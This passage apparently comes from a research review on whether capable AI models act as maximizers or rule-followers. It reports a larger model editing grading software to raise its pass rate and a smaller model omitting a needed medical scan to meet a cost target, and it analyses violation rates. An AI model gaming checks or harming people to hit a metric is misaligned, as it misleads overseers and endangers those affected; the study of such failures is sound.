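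Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these models to runaway optimizers, and suggest that language models may fall back on maximizing a single thing when confused. The comparison is partly doubtful, because the reward in the first task fell as the quantity moved away from its target. The model could see this, so an agent maximizing its reward would have stopped. Another of their hypotheses, that a model increasingly copies the pattern of its own recent actions, explains the steady increases of five at least as well. Under either explanation, these runs count against the view that weak optimizers fail gently, because a model with no evident plan and very little search still moved the quantity thousands of units from its target.

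### What changes when a model gets better

Many of these studies compare larger models with smaller ones, or newer models with older ones. These comparisons usually don't test optimization strength alone, because a more capable model tends to differ in its training, in how well it searches and in how well it understands rules.

Li and colleagues found that these differences can have opposite effects. They compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model on the same 80 runs. In ten of them the smaller model behaved acceptably and the larger one did not, while the reverse happened in four. In one scenario about grading students, the smaller model ran the assessment software as its instructions described and accepted a disappointing pass rate. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and changed it until every student passed. The strength explanation predicts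 this result, since the larger model's wider search found an option that the smaller one never considered.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the pattern was reversed. The larger model behaved acceptably in 13 runs where the smaller one did not, and did worse in only one. In a medical scenario, the smaller model left out an expensive scan to stay within a cost target. The larger one identified that the patient might need urgent surgery, so it ordered the scan and missed the target.

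A single violation rate hides the difference between these two cases. Roughly,

violation rate = (chance of finding a way to cheat) × (chance of using it once found).

Suppose a small model finds a way to break a rule 20% of the time and uses it in 80% of those cases, while a large model finds one 80% of the time and uses it in 20%. Both have a violation rate of 16%. The large model is far better at finding ways to break the rule and far less likely to use them, but a researcher who saw only the violation rates would conclude that size made no difference.

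The same difficulty affects the evidence on preferences. Larger models might give more consistent answers because they are becoming maximizers, because they read the questions more accurately, or because companies train them more carefully. Vaid avoids this problem by keeping each model's weights fixed, but changes only the model's surroundings. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues avoid it by giving every agent the same planner, but their rescue agents never search harder. Gao and colleagues vary the selection pressure on a single model, but their reward-model experiments include no rules.

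Experimenters could combine these methods in a fair test by giving one model either a flawed score or a flawed rule and varying how many plans it compares before acting. They would still have to decide which errors in the score and the rule count as equivalent. At the railway junction, a wrong score for the crash and a missing rule against it each concern one setting out of four, but only the wrong score gives the controller a reason to choose the crash.
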